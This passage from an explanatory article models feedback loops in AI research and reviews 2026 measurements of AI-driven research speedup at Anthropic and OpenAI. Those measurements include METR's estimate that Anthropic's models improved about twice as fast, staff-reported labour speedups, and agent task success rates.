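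Delay limits how fast the effects can grow, but not whether they grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 every year. More staff and chips bring growth closer to that limit but cannot push it past. To grow faster than that, the company has to shorten the delay or raise the reproduction number.

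Burtsev also shows why a takeoff may be temporary. As a research approach nears its limits, further progress gets harder and the reproduction number falls below 1. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. In one illustrative scenario, the number is only slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AI reaches human-level ability. AI still reaches that level in about 13 years, instead of 24 without feedback. In another scenario, the number never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time by nearly three years. These figures depend on values Burtsev chose and are not forecasts.

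Companies can also accelerate together when none could do so alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to an average of 0.6 similar improvements at the same company and 0.5 at the other. Each company's own reproduction number is only 0.6, but their combined number is 1.1. Measuring only one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Data from outside the loop

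A system cannot learn new facts about the world merely by rewriting itself. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses this point against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that a self-improving AI could quickly become far more intelligent than people. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. If effort rises with intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that if difficulty also rises in step with intelligence, growth approaches a straight line.

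Benthall then considers a system that predicts events by updating its beliefs in response to data. It could improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting more data. Accuracy has a maximum, and the hardware limits speed. The starting assumptions are by definition what the system believes before seeing any data, so it has no intelligent way of improving them. Only data has no clear limit, and it has to come from outside. Benthall concludes that an explosion through self-modification alone is very unlikely.

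The limits on accuracy and speed may be a long way off. Algorithmic improvements have cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, and current methods may still be far from the best possible. A loop can also test different starting assumptions on data it already has and keep those that predict best. The learning rule Disco57 came from a similar process.

The need for outside data slows loops more in some subjects than in others. In Go, software and mathematics, a computer can produce and check new examples quickly. Medicine and robotics often need observations from patients or machines, which take time to collect however fast the AI is. Benthall's argument is therefore a good reason to expect uneven progress, but a much weaker reason to expect AI research itself to stop accelerating, because most AI experiments run on computers. But some of the most useful data for AI research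 may come from people's judgements, which are slow to collect.

### Measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most direct evidence of a company-wide speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

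The estimate, which used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

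METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current speedup to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this judgement properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's own position had been close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report.

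If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a speedup of about ten times. Suppose algorithms and training computing normally contribute equally to progress. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for total progress to double. If labour and experiments are equally important to algorithmic progress, tripling it takes about nine times as much labour (the square root of 9 is 3). Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

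These figures are evidence against the view that the need to run experiments limits progress very strictly. If labour could not replace computing power at all, more AI labour could not have doubled the speed of progress without many more chips. This inference assumes that METR was right to credit AI with most of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

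A loop below the acceleration threshold can still double in speed, since feedback of 9 per cent per point would eventually be enough. Cotra says that if the speedup compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each new model adds. If the speedup reported by staff rose from 4 to 12 times while the index rose by seven points, labour would have grown by about 17 per cent per point. Research effort would have grown by only about 8 per cent per point if labour and computing power matter equally. The same reports could therefore place Anthropic above or below the 15 per cent threshold, depending on how much computing power matters.

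METR's measurements of publicly available models also show rapid progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. At this rate, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, but that counts as acceleration only if the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The tasks are also mostly in software, and people chose them and defined success.

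Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Claude models, and people supervised the work. If that 26 per cent had taken no human time and the rest had gone at its old speed, the work overall would have been about 1.35 times as fast. Most of any tenfold speedup in labour would therefore have to come from AI helping with work that people still led.

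Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers directing and reviewing Claude's code instead of writing it themselves. Each engineer contributed about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*.

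OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers still chose the tasks and had to deal with the failures. If success on each task is independent, an agent with a 46 per cent success rate would complete three in a row only about one time in ten, so a day's work would usually still need a person.

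None of these measurements isolates the effect of one better model on the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but AI could replace some of the human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also publish the share of their research budget they spend on running AI models, since the economists found almost no data on it.
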